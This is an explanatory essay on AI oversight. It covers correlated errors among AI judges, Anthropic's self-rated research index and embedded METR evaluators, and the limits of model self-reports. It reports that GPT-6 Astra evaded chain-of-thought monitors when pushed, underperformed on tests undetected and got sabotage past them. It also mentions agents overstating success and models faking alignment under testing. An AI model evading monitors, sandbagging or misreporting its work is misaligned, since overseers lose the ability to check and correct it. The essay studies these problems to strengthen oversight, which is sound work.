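The teacher can't judge how strong her platform's isolation is, so she has to trust the company that built it. That is still better than trusting the agent, because the company's engineers can order an agent to attack a practice database and then check the records themselves for changes. If they find a flaw, they can fix it for every customer at once, but until they do, every customer has the same flaw.

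## What does the distinction suggest for overseeing AI in general?

The yoga teacher has to trust her platform's engineers because she can't inspect their work. A government has much the same problem with an AI company, and the company's staff increasingly have it with their own models. Overseers who can't judge the work can still ask where the evidence about it comes from.

### Older rules for the same problem

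Investors can't go through a company's accounts themselves, so they rely on an auditor. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars an accounting firm from keeping the books of a listed company that it also audits, because the firm would be checking its own work. The Act also has a committee of independent directors choose the auditor, instead of the company's managers.

Separation of duties means dividing a job so that nobody can both do damage and hide it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology gives an example in its catalogue of security controls: the staff who grant access to a computer system shouldn't also manage the records used to audit it.

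For software whose failure could kill someone, developers can bring in independent reviewers. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking systems and software, describes reviewers who form their own understanding of the problem, choose what to test, report without needing the developers' approval, and have a budget the developers don't control.

Separating duties works because people differ. A cashier who steals may need the bookkeeper's help to hide it, and the bookkeeper may refuse. If one AI agent handles the cash and another keeps the books, but both run on the same model, the separation achieves less because the two may well fail together.

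### How alike are two models' mistakes?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a way to measure this. Counting how often two models agree isn't enough, because accurate models agree simply by being right. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on at least 81 percent of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

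similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the models are right with probabilities *a* and *b*, and each question has *k* options, then:

chance agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1)

The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option.

Suppose two models each get 80 percent of five-option questions right. If they were independent, they would give the same answer 65 percent of the time (0.64 + 0.04/4). If they give the same answer 80 percent of the time, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 0.43. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than independent models would. The full measure, called CAPA, also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers count as more alike than two that confidently disagree.

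Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and this held after controlling for the models' accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama got 51 percent right on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen model got 41 percent.

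Models' mistakes also overlap more as the models become more accurate. Goel and colleagues found this by dividing 130 models into five groups by accuracy and comparing each model with others in its group from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and using a different model architecture may not prevent it. People are most likely to turn to AI judges when they can no longer find a model's mistakes themselves, and by then the judges may be more likely to share those mistakes.

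Differences between models can also help in training. In another experiment, larger models learned from the answers of smaller models that had already trained on the tasks. The larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 percent, passing the smaller models' 79.2 percent, and it rose most on tasks where the two models' mistakes had differed most. An overseer choosing a second model may therefore do better with one that makes different mistakes from the first than with the highest-ranked one.

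These are correlations from multiple-choice questions answered by models released before February 2025. Checking a solution can be easier than finding one, which would give AI judges an advantage that these questions don't measure. But Kim and colleagues found the same rise with accuracy, and the current models in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* did poorly as code reviewers.

### Three claims from September 2026

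Outsiders can use the four questions to examine claims that Anthropic and OpenAI made in September 2026. The questions have to cover the company as well as the model, because either could be the source of a misleading result.

| | Claude's share of Anthropic's research | What Astra's written reasoning reveals | What embedded evaluators find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the evidence? | Staff and agents leave records, and Claude rates them | The model | The evaluators, largely from the company's records and systems |
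| Who can change it? | The company, and perhaps agents that write the records | The model, while writing | The company, before the evaluators see it |
| Who carries it to the overseer? | The company | Software that records the text | The evaluators, after any redactions |
| Who decides whether the check runs? | The company | The company | The company, unless a law requires it |

### Claude rates Claude's share of the work

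Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes figures that would let the public follow how far AI is building its own successors. One is an index of how much of Anthropic's AI research and development Claude "leads", which rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is the fifth of six levels on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. At this level, Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the level below, it does large parts of a task under close direction.

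According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude studied how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels.

Using records is better than asking Claude how much it contributed. A separate grader may also avoid the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found when models rate their own answers. But the grader still shares Claude's training, and some of the records may contain agents' overstated reports of success. More than 90 percent of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and at least 64 percent was just below "leads", so a slightly more generous grader could raise the index considerably.

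Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. People could address this risk by rating a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. The public would still depend on Anthropic to choose the sample fairly and publish the result, but would no longer depend on Claude alone to judge its own importance.

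Anthropic's figures on supervision have a different weakness, which is that they don't show how many harmful actions go undetected. Mint reports that an automatic monitor checked more than a billion decisions by Anthropic's agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. The low rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed most of what they did wrong. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and people see about 50 of them. To estimate how many harmful actions the monitoring misses, staff would have to plant known ones and count how many get through.

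### Written reasoning that became harder to monitor

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers use other models to monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. Software records the text as the model writes it, so it reaches the monitor unaltered, but the model still determines what the text contains.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra is better at controlling what it writes and less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past them. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, and had taken this as good news for monitoring. A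 safeguard can therefore depend more on the model's honesty when a new model arrives, even if nobody changes the safeguard.

The evasion tests don't depend much on Astra's honesty. The researchers had told the model to misbehave, so they knew what the monitors should catch. A model could hide its skill by getting caught on purpose, but it can't fake an evasion it isn't capable of, so the tests give a minimum estimate of Astra's ability to evade monitoring. They don't show how often it would do so without being told to, and OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from such tests.

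In the same document, OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned, meaning more likely to act as its developers intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Weaker monitoring could explain part of this difference. Suppose a monitor that relies on written reasoning catches 80 percent of Sol's misbehaviour and 40 percent of Astra's (invented figures). Astra would then receive half as many flags even if it misbehaved just as often, so the number of flags alone can't show that it behaves better. However, a monitor that also checks the model's actions would be harder to evade, and OpenAI has other evidence of better behaviour, so weaker monitoring may explain only a small part of the difference.

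OpenAI had little to gain commercially from announcing that its new model was harder to monitor, so that claim is more believable than the claim of better alignment. It concludes that developers need ways of auditing models beyond reading their reasoning. Records of commands and changed files would help, since they show what a model did, though not why. The need may grow if other companies extend the technique used in Astra until people can't read models' reasoning at all, which safety experts fear, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026).

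### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes that a company's reports about itself have a basic limit, because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposes giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

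By mid-October, six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had company computers and office space at Anthropic. For its review of an earlier risk report, METR had used nonpublic documents, written answers and interviews that Anthropic supplied. Someone with an employee's access can also look for records that the company didn't think to hand over or didn't want to.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the limits of the arrangement. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may publicly question the redactions. Evaluators with the lowest of three levels of access need Anthropic's approval to publish, unlike the independent reviewers in IEEE 1012.

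Anthropic also chooses its evaluators. It compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but a bank examiner works for the regulator, and the bank can't choose a different one. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic calls the comparison imperfect. Anthropic's conditions do, however, bar evaluators from owning shares in the company or depending on it financially.

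METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what such access can produce. Its main finding, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, which outsiders can't weigh for themselves, so they have to rely on METR's judgment. They do still know that the evidence exists and that it mattered to the conclusions.

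METR's estimate doesn't confirm the 26 percent index, because the index measures a share of work and the estimate measures speed. If the tasks Claude led had once taken 26 percent of working time and now took none, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Any further acceleration would have to come from Claude's help with the remaining tasks or from something other than AI.

Evaluators may also need AI to search the records. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, far more than six people could follow. If the evaluators use Claude to decide which records to read, their findings will again depend partly on Claude. Using a different model, and having people read a random sample themselves, would reduce that dependence.

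In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legislation that would include embedded evaluators. A law could stop the company from deciding whether to admit them. Depending on how legislators wrote it, the company might still choose the evaluator and control redactions.

### What self-reports can add

METR's investigation took months, whereas asking a model what it did takes almost no time. The answer can also contain information that outside evidence lacks. A log can show that an agent deleted a file, but not whether it mistook the file for a duplicate or was hiding an error. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that reading chains of thought has helped OpenAI's researchers reduce misbehaviour. But OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the method "fragile".

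Admissions of misbehaviour are often the most useful part of a model's self-report. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 10 percent of tasks, admits it 60 percent of the time, and wrongly accuses itself in 2 percent of the other tasks. An admission raises the probability that it misbehaved from 10 to 77 percent, so the task is well worth investigating. Without an admission, the probability falls only to about 4 percent. If the model never admits its most serious misbehaviour, the lack of an admission is no evidence that such misbehaviour hasn't happened.

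Developers can also train models to be honest, as OpenAI did with confessions, and measure how honest they are. But to score reports for honesty, developers need to know what happened in at least some cases. If they check 1,000 reports and find none false, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.3 percent of such reports are false. This holds only for reports like the ones they checked. Models may behave differently where nobody knows the answer, which is also where overseers most need honest reports.

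A model may also behave better when it can tell someone is testing it. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants evaluators who can recognise when an evaluation has failed, for example because a model is only pretending to be aligned.

Overseers don't have to check every report independently. If a model writes 10,000 reports, 100 of them false, and people check a random 5 percent, they will examine five false ones on average, and the chance that they examine none is about 0.6 percent. The model mustn't be able to predict which reports they will check, and the checks have to use evidence that it can't alter. Random checks are a good way to measure how often a model misreports. But if only one of the 10,000 reports is false and it conceals a disaster, the same checks have a 95 percent chance of missing it.

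### Where the comparison with coding breaks down

Most advice, research and policy is harder to test or undo than software. A programmer can run a booking app a thousand times in a test copy, change one line and run it again. If the new version deletes the bookings, a backup can restore them. Some other work is even easier to check than software, such as a mathematical proof in a formal language, where a computer can verify every step.

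Suppose the yoga teacher asks an AI model whether to sign a five-year lease on a studio. She can't test how the business would do before she signs. If the studio fails, she won't know whether the advice was bad or she was unlucky. She can check the facts behind the recommendation, such as the rent and the number of students she would need, but not the model's judgment that the area suits a yoga studio.

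Research can go wrong without producing a visible error. Other people can repeat an experiment that a model reports as successful, but they may never try an idea it reports as not worth pursuing, so a mistaken rejection can go unnoticed indefinitely. A laboratory could limit this by picking some rejected ideas at random and having people or a very different model investigate them, though that would take far more work than rerunning a test.

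Isolation is also less useful for advice. An agent without the password to a live database can still build a booking page, but an adviser is useful only if people act on what it tells them. A government can require officials to approve an AI model's recommendation on pension policy, as a coding platform requires a click before changing the live database. But if the officials can't judge the recommendation without the model's explanation, they depend on its honesty, just as the teacher reading an agent's description of a command depends on the agent's.

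The government could try the policy in one region first, or ask the model for dated predictions and have someone else score them. Both provide evidence that the model doesn't control, but they can take years, and by then a newer model may be giving the advice. Some decisions don't allow a trial because no one can undo them, such as going to war or letting other people copy a dangerous model.
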